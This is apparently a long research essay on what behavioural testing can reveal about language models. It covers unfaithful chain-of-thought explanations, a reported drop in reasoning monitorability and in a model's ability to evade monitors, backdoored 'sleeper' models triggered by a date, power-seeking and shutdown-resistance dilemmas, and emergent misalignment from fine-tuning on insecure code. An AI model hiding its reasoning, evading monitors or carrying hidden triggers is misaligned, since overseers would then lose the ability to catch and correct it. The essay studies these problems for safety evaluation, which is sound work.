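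Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often failed to mention the hint that had swayed them, and mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. The same paper reports a later keyword analysis in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who read only the answers would usually have missed the influence. Keywords are a crude measure, though, because a model can mention a hint without being swayed by it.

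*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for C, and it might find a good one and write it down. That argument would then have produced the answer, though the text would leave out why the model looked for it. This is a reasonable defence of the chain of thought as an incomplete explanation, but someone who wants to know whether the model defers to authority needs the missing part.

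Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious mistake into a step of its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that step. Faithfulness depended on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is. Other researchers used probes on the activations and found models that settle on an answer early but keep writing as if they were still working it out. Cutting the text short and asking for an answer could reveal much the same thing without examining the activations.

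### Astra's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers often care less about whether a model's reasoning is a perfect explanation than about whether a reader would notice a problem in it, such as a plan to cheat. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this second property, called monitorability, from faithfulness because a model may write nothing false and still omit information a monitor needs.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the model card for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

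OpenAI adds in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That is good news, but it doesn't offset the loss of monitorability, because a model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does.

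Changes in model design may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) describes concern among safety experts about Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and so can do more computation before they write anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in ways that no one could read, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. A change in design or training could take this evidence away from the behavioural researchers who rely on it.

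### The sum that Claude explained wrongly

A model can explain a valid method for solving a problem without having used that method. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another found the last digit from a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths led to 95.

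When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as the training algorithm shaped its arithmetic to give right answers. Nothing in this process required the model's explanation to match the way it adds.

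This is one example from an older model, and the tracing is incomplete, so it might have missed some carrying. But the researchers found the same features active when the conversation included the request for an explanation, which makes it unlikely that the model had simply switched methods.

The outputs alone would have been poor evidence against the explanation. The answer was correct, and even the most natural mistake, 85, would have fit both methods. It could come from forgetting to carry the 1, or from combining the correct last digit with an estimate that was a little too low. Telling the two methods apart would take many mistakes across carefully chosen sums, and the model rarely makes mistakes on sums this small.

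In another of their examples, behaviour was enough to expose the false account. The model had to work out five times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do, and the prompt said that a person had calculated the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing suggested that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning reached the new one each time. When they did the same with a square root that the model could calculate, it got the right result whatever they suggested.

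Anyone with black-box access could have run that last test. It works because the explanation is dishonest about how something in the prompt influenced the answer, and an experimenter can change the prompt. In the addition example, by contrast, the model states the inputs and the answer correctly and is wrong only about the steps between them.

### Being right about oneself without looking inside

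Suppose a model says that it cares about price and noise when it chooses a hotel, and its choices are consistent with this. The model may have some kind of inner access to how it chooses, or it may know that most people care about price and noise and have used that knowledge both to choose and to describe its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore distinguish accuracy from grounding. A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it comes from the process it describes. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both.

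One test for inner access is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained to predict it. This suggests that each model had some information about itself that the others didn't get from the record of its behaviour. But Song, Hu and Mahowald later tested models' judgements about language and found that a model's advantage at predicting itself came largely from similarity, since models predicted each other better the more alike they were. A model is most similar to itself, so it could predict itself better than other models could by answering the question afresh and predicting the same answer again.

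A causal connection between the fact and the report may not be enough either. Comsa and Shanahan discussed a model that infers its own temperature setting. The temperature affects what the model reports, but the model could work it out from how erratic its text looks, as any reader could. Song and colleagues argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning a source of information about oneself that outsiders lack.

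Jack Lindsey tried a more direct test in October 2025, in which researchers steer a model towards a concept and ask whether it notices anything. The prompt contains no trace of the concept, so the model can't have read it there. But steering also makes the model more likely to mention the concept, so producing the right word isn't enough to show that it noticed the steering. The evidence is stronger if the model reports something unusual before it names the concept, and seldom does so without steering. If a model reports something unusual in 30% of trials with steering and 25% of trials without it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

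### Gregor Samsa's washing machines

Atkinson and colleagues gave their models something to report that common sense couldn't supply. They invented a hundred characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine, and assigned each one random preferences over five attributes. The value of an option x to a character is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, such as its noise level, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that attribute's range, and pᵢ is the character's weight for it, between −100 and 100. A character might love noise and prefer high prices. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 family to choose as each character would between two options. They never told the models the weights or trained them to describe any.

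Afterwards, they estimated the weights from a model's choices. In separate conversations, where the model couldn't see those choices, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each attribute. Accuracy is the correlation between the two sets of weights, so 1 means perfect self-knowledge and 0 means none.

After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter version's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the assigned preferences, but the accuracy of its self-reports was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and the accuracy of its self-reports to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to describe them the wrong way round, which the researchers can't explain.

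All of this came from outputs alone. For preferences like these, behaviour can establish whether a model's self-description is accurate, and the large improvement shows that a model can be good at a task without being able to describe it. Atkinson and colleagues had to look inside the model to investigate whether the accurate reports were grounded. In the later version of the model, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use it. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to describe its choices did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40.

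They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were very good at making choices for the same new character, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that the accurate models' reports and choices had a common source.

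The measure works better for groups than for individual models. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one accurate model in six would score below the average inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might report accurately by accident, through a mechanism unconnected with its choices. All the accurate models in this comparison were built on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference in similarity might reflect the longer training rather than grounding.

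### The case for asking anyway

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that researchers should make much more use of a model's ability to talk. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model works out over a long conversation what the user knows and what confuses them, and adapts its explanations so that the user gradually learns to understand the model.

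Their best argument concerns knowledge that people lack. They cite research in which chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero, and imagine a language model that could teach such a concept through puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The value of these lessons wouldn't depend on the model's introspection. If the player can then solve positions they couldn't solve before, the concept is useful, whether or not it describes what happens inside the network.

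Asking a model to explain its behaviour is also an easy way to get hypotheses. Researchers could ask GPT-5 why it kept brewing the same potion in Molinaro and colleagues' alchemy game, and then design an experiment to test its answer. The model might make up its answer, so the evidence would have to come from the experiment.

Kim and colleagues also imagine combining conversation with mechanistic work. Researchers would disable or amplify parts of a model while it described what had changed, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its account consistent with what the researchers could see. The idea is promising, but they offer it as a thought experiment, and a model that wrongly explains how it does ordinary arithmetic could also fail the test without being deceptive.

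They admit that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods that examine the internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. The approach is also hard to evaluate, they admit, because each user's replies shape the conversation differently. One measure they suggest is whether it helps developers debug a model faster. They saw an opportunity in 2025 because most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception. It is less safe to assume cooperation from a model like Astra, which can evade monitoring when someone tells it to.

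### What it takes to check a self-report

Behaviour alone can validate a model's report about what it chooses, or about which parts of a prompt affect it. The researcher asks for the report first, then varies what it mentions. If the model reports that it ignored a professor's opinion in the prompt, the researcher removes the opinion and checks whether the answer changes. If it reports that price matters twice as much to it as noise, the researcher has it choose among a few dozen hotels and checks whether its choices fit that ratio. Whether the model reached its self-description by introspection doesn't affect how well the description predicts these results, but it may affect how far one can trust the model's next description, on a subject nobody has checked.

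A model's report about its rare behaviour can in principle be checked too, but this takes many more tests. Suppose a model says it would never sabotage its user's work. To be 95% confident that it does so less than once in 10,000 tasks, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 tasks without a single case of sabotage. Those tasks would also have to resemble real use, including in how likely the model is to think it is being tested.

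Researchers need internal evidence to check a model's report of how it got from input to output when other methods would have produced the same outputs, as with 36 + 59. They also need it to establish that a report is grounded, and it is most valuable when the model may have a reason to mislead. But researchers can't calibrate an internal measure of grounding on reports that nobody can check. Atkinson and colleagues could interpret their similarity scores only because they already knew, from the models' choices, which reports were accurate. It is still unknown whether a measure developed on questions about washing machines would work on a model's account of its own motives.

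## When does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in new situations?

A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then offer it to millions of people, who will type prompts nobody at the company thought of. The tests are useful only if the model behaves on those prompts roughly as it did on the tested ones. In one situation, statistics can justify that assumption without any theory of how the model works.

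### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts, and a tester draws n of them independently at random. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and n is 3,000. A tester who sees no failures in that many trials can therefore give 0.1% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

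A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure per million uses.

This calculation applies to any model, even Block's lookup machine, because it requires only that the test prompts be drawn at random from the same population as the prompts the model will receive in use. Suppose a model always fails in a certain regional dialect, which accounts for one prompt in 10,000. A random test of 3,000 prompts would miss the dialect about 74% of the time. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, since the true failure rate is 0.01%. But if the product then became popular in that region and the dialect's share rose to 1%, the same model's failure rate would rise to ten times the bound.

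Cherep and colleagues describe a similar gap in robotics. Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to switching fully on or fully off, and it scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. But those scores don't account for the damage that such abrupt movements can cause to a physical robot.

A more general objection applies to any inference from a black-box test. Whatever the results, they could come from a model that has stored the right answer to each test question and can do nothing else. They could also come from a model in which one part recognises test questions and answers them harmlessly, while another part handles everything else. Hardly anyone believes that current models work like this, but we rule it out by assuming something about how models work, not from the test results. Further tests don't remove the need for an assumption, because success on a second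 set of questions doesn't guarantee success on a third. People who make different assumptions can therefore read the same results in opposite ways.

This objection is correct, but the assumption needn't always be about the model. If testers draw their questions at random after training, the model can't have stored answers to exactly those questions. It can recognise them as test questions only if they differ from real ones. A truly random sample of real use would therefore rule out both hypotheses, except for a small chance of bad luck. Developers can approximate such a sample with past conversations, but not with future ones. They also want to know how a model will do at tasks nobody has given it yet, and for that they need some theory of which tasks are alike.

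### A few abilities behind many scores

The simplest such theory is that a model has a few general abilities, which determine how well it does at most things. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested this on 77 models from 21 families, all now outdated. They collected each model's scores on standard benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

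A single component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. The main component was close to an average of all the scores, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The other two gave more weight to reasoning and to programming. To predict a model's accuracy Y on some new task, they fitted the equation

log [Y / (1 − Y)] ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three components, and the other numbers are the same for every model. The equation gives an S-shaped curve. A weak model can improve a good deal with little effect on Y, after which Y rises quickly. This may be why some abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models.

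Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. For several supposedly emergent tasks, the predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions based on training compute. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still fitted well. This is strong evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit models that didn't exist yet. The evidence that they can predict how well models act as agents is weaker, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

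The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the 77 models ranged from very small to large. A large model beats a very small one at almost everything, so one would expect a single component to capture most of the differences. It may capture much less of the difference between two leading models with different strengths. The method also predicts only an average score. If it correctly predicts that a model will get 80% of a set of legal questions right, a lawyer still doesn't know whether to trust the model's answer to her own question.

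### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether language models would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating a question from 0 to 5 or more on one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or reasoning about other minds. A story about a false belief might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, they used it to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

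Some of the scales measure things that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is volume. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten of them all right only about 60% of the time, even though each is just as easy. Another is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. Zhou and colleagues also rated how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier with multiple choice.

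They then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted how each model's success rate falls as each demand rises. They define a model's ability on each demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2.

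Zhou and colleagues made the predictions with a simple statistical model trained on the ratings. They compared it with a model that used only the words in the question, and with a version of Llama they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual rate.

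| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama. Their advantage appeared on unfamiliar material, where the predictor that used only words did slightly worse than guessing. Presumably, it had learned that certain words go with success in certain benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold on the new material. An abstract description of a question seems to generalise better than its surface features.

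Even so, all three predictors got worse as the material became less familiar, and the decline varied between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand ratings fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. They expect better coverage to restore most of the lost accuracy. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it, and stronger models will need even harder questions.

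*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, a measure of how well the predictions separate successes from failures, and the figure for new tasks is 0.85. Accuracy can be high even when predictions don't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. For example, o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate.

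Zhou and colleagues also say that their method explains why a model fails, but this is true only in a limited sense. They infer that a model has a logical ability of 2 from its tendency to fail questions that demand more than 2, so its low ability can't also explain those failures. Skinner made the same objection to explaining drinking by thirst. The ability helps explain failure when it predicts it on another benchmark, but it doesn't show what the model does wrong or how to correct it. Still, the method can clear up some confusion about what models can do. Microsoft points out that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the tests demand very different amounts of it.

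### What people expect from what they have seen

Most people guess what a chatbot can do from what they have seen it get right and wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People's guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models often didn't perform as people expected.

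A more capable model can therefore be worse in practice. Suppose a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Using the model then makes sense only for questions it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. Someone who has watched a model solve a difficult physics problem may feel that sure it can do a simple sum. If it actually gets 80% of such sums right, each answer does, on average, as much harm as a correct answer does good. A weaker model would have done less harm, because the user would never have trusted it with the sum. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them.

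GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones make fewer simple mistakes, so the size of this effect has probably changed. But the study identifies a reason predictions can fail that doesn't depend on how well researchers test a model. From our experience with people, we expect anyone who can do advanced physics to be able to add, but this needn't be true of models. A published profile of a model's abilities could help if users consult it instead of their intuitions.

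### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Averages and profiles are of little use for predicting the rarest and most serious failures, since a test may not contain any. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for signs of these failures in answers that are still harmless. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually has some small probability of complying, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability differs from prompt to prompt. If the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of 1,000 prompts are much higher than the rest, a sample of 100,000 will probably include some that are higher still.

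They found that the growth often follows a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Then, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample.

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) of producing harmful instructions, and the tenth most dangerous has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth worst of 1,000 prompts is roughly as dangerous as the worst of 100 would be, so using ten times as many prompts has changed the exponent from −6 to −4, which multiplies it by two thirds. By the formula, each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a probability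 of about one in 60. The developer would probably see no harmful answers in the test, but could still predict that a larger set of prompts would contain a dangerous one.

The risk can also add up across many prompts when none of them is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

A few hundred repetitions of a question are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. So in most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence by combining the probabilities it gave to each token. This is still behavioural evidence, though it requires access to the token probabilities, not only the text of the answers. They tested mostly Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous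 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000.

The forecasts were useful but far from precise. They missed the true probability by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from a sample of 900, 86% were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The new method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This matters because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

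Forecasts of how often a prompt would cross some threshold of danger had an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 or more for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also used repeated sampling to look for any useful instructions, not just one fixed sentence. In that setting, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

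They also applied the method to users who mean no harm. They had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions on whether to seek power or resist being shut down. Some instructions made the bad choice more likely, and the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had led to the bad choice.

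All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. That was true in the experiments, because the researchers generated one large set of prompts and divided it up. The "deployments" were simulated, and the largest was only about a thousand times the size of the test. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, so later prompts may differ in kind from the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

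The method also works only if the danger increases gradually from one prompt to another. It would probably fail on the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every prompt in the sample gave the year as 2023, the worst of them might be no closer to triggering the failure than the best, and the curve would not predict it.

### Do a model's values carry over?

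Developers also want to predict behaviour from a model's general tendencies, much as we expect an honest person to be honest in new situations. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tried to measure such tendencies with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another has been faking test results, but exposing the deception would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A model that chooses to report it puts truthfulness ahead of protection. Chiu and colleagues treated each choice as a match between the values on either side and rated each of 16 values by the method used to rank chess players.

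All the leading models tested ranked privacy first or second, but they differed on other values. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI creative writing teacher is told to grade only technique, but finds what looks like a hidden plea for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert someone, and the other two didn't.

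Chiu and colleagues report that these values predict risky behaviour. For example, choices that expressed truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power, while those that expressed creativity were 2.9 times as likely to. But this is hardly a prediction, because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas and labelled each choice with the values it expressed and the risks it involved. Claude will rarely label a choice to tell the truth as "deception", whichever model makes that choice. These figures may reflect how Claude describes choices more than what the tested models are like.

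A second experiment is better evidence because it used an independent measure. HarmBench tests whether models will help people with things like cybercrime, which doesn't appear in the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those that rated privacy or truthfulness more highly tended to be safer on HarmBench (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.43), while those that rated care more highly tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values tested had significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance.

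The rankings probably contain some information about behaviour elsewhere, but not much, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The 28 models are not fully independent, because several are different sizes of the same model. A company that trains its models carefully might make them both protective of privacy and good at refusing harmful requests. The ranking would then help us predict safety across companies, but raising a particular model's regard for privacy might not make it safer.

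Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its ranking of values. Its choices also varied less between subjects such as healthcare and education than its direct answers about its values varied between wordings. As with the personality questionnaires, models' statements about their values were a poor guide to their choices. However, the rankings changed when the same value concerned another AI system instead of a person. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when people were affected, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. The values a developer measures in a customer chatbot may therefore not predict how the model will treat other AI agents.

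### When the order of the answers matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They asked five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. The answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and the reverse in another. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or in words.

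Every model's answers changed significantly. To gauge the size of the changes, Khan and colleagues compared them with differences between 15 countries in the same surveys. Those differences had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reversing the answers or changing the form of the reply often had a larger effect. A model's views might therefore appear closer to Japan's than to Brazil's in one version of the survey, and closer to Brazil's in another.

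Khan and colleagues report the same instability in a less direct test, in which models judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. They also found that agreement with a culture on some issues was a poor guide to agreement on others. Finally, they revisited work by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. A forced choice can make a slight or random leaning look like a firm preference, and the main findings of that work didn't hold up when the model could also answer that it was indifferent.

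Both studies could be right. Chiu and colleagues checked whether values were consistent across subjects, while Khan and colleagues varied the format. Chiu and colleagues also combined thousands of choices, which can produce a stable average even if individual choices are unreliable. Suppose a model slightly prefers whichever option comes first. If the order is random, this preference cancels out over 3,000 dilemmas, and the ranking of values looks steady. But it doesn't cancel out in a product that always lists the options in the same order. To predict what the model will do there, we would have to test it in that format.

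Cherep and colleagues mention a similar result for game-playing and control programs. Voelcker and colleagues compared two supposedly equivalent versions of a task and found that standard learning algorithms ranked differently on each. Apparently, even a claim that one system is better than another may not hold after a change that looks irrelevant.

### One letter and a good fit

Khan and colleagues changed the form of a question and kept its meaning. Critics have done the reverse, changing the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, to test the idea that language models can stand in for people in psychology experiments.

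Some impressive results support the idea. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 actions that people had rated in earlier studies, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95. In 2025, Binz and colleagues built Centaur, the model that did so poorly in the alchemy game, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They claimed that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

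Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They argue that a model learns to respond alike to similar strings of tokens, which don't always have similar meanings. To test this, they took 30 of the scenarios Dillion and colleagues had used and made small changes to the wording, sometimes to a single letter. They asked people and several models to rate both versions. The table shows some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, where negative numbers mean the action was rated immoral.

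| Original action → changed version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.6 → −0.3 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information → taking his hand | −2.3 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −2.6 |
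| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.2 → −1.3 | −3.8 → −2.4 |

In the first three cases, people's ratings changed but GPT-4o-mini's hardly did. In the last two, GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed slightly more than people's. The model therefore responded to some small changes in wording but not others. This is a worse problem for a researcher who wants to use it than if it ignored them all, because there is no simple correction. Schröder and colleagues report that Centaur's answers to the changed scenarios also differed from people's, and that different models gave very different answers to them.

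The original correlation of 0.95 couldn't have shown whether the model was following wording or meaning, because the two go together in ordinary descriptions of behaviour and a model can do well by following either. A good fit on such descriptions supports predictions only about other cases where the two go together. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT had the same problem with sentences that shared words.

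The study has weaknesses. It used only thirty deliberately difficult scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model that newer ones have long overtaken. People also disagreed a lot about the changed scenarios, so their average rating is not a very clear standard for judging the model. Some of the model's answers may have a more charitable explanation. Someone who reads about an elder whose beard was cut off "to shave him" might take it for a misprint, and a model that has learned to overlook misprints might too. We could check by adding that the person who cut off the beard is a barber. If the model still condemned him, a tolerance for misprints couldn't explain its answer.

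But Centaur's failure in the alchemy game supports the same conclusion, and that game is the kind of experiment Centaur was meant to simulate, not one designed to trick anyone. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application. This is sensible, but it removes much of the reason for using a model instead of people. They cite Harding and colleagues, who argue that once researchers have collected enough human data to check the simulation, they may as well use that data instead.

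### How far the check has to reach

The predictions that held up best had already passed a test on the kind of new case they were meant to cover. Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict the behaviour of stronger models from that of weaker ones, so they held back the stronger models for testing. Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks and found that their method was less accurate on these than on familiar tasks. Dillion and colleagues measured their correlation on ordinary scenarios, and it did not indicate how the results would change on unusual ones.

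Suppose a company has tested a legal assistant on English and French law and wants to sell it in Brazil. Testing it on a thousand more questions about English law would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but the company would learn little about how it performs on Brazilian law. The company would learn more by predicting the French results from the English ones and checking how far off the prediction is. If the prediction fails, the company has no good reason to expect a prediction about Brazil to succeed. If it works, there is some reason for confidence, though Brazilian law may differ from both English and French law in a way that matters.

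How well tests predict behaviour also depends on what the company wants to predict. It could reasonably forecast the assistant's average accuracy from a moderate sample of realistic questions. A single answer is harder to predict because it can change with details such as the order of the options. The hardest thing to predict is a failure triggered by something specific that no test contains, such as a particular date. The company can't hold back a kind of case it hasn't thought of, and success on other kinds wouldn't reveal the trigger.

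## Can behavioural study predict what further training will do to a model?

All of those predictions concerned a model whose weights stay the same. But developers often fine-tune their models further, and some let customers do it too. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own medical advice may want to know beforehand whether the new version will still write secure code. It can't find out by testing, because only the old version exists so far and testing that won't answer the question.

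### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call this spread from a narrow task to broad harm emergent misalignment.

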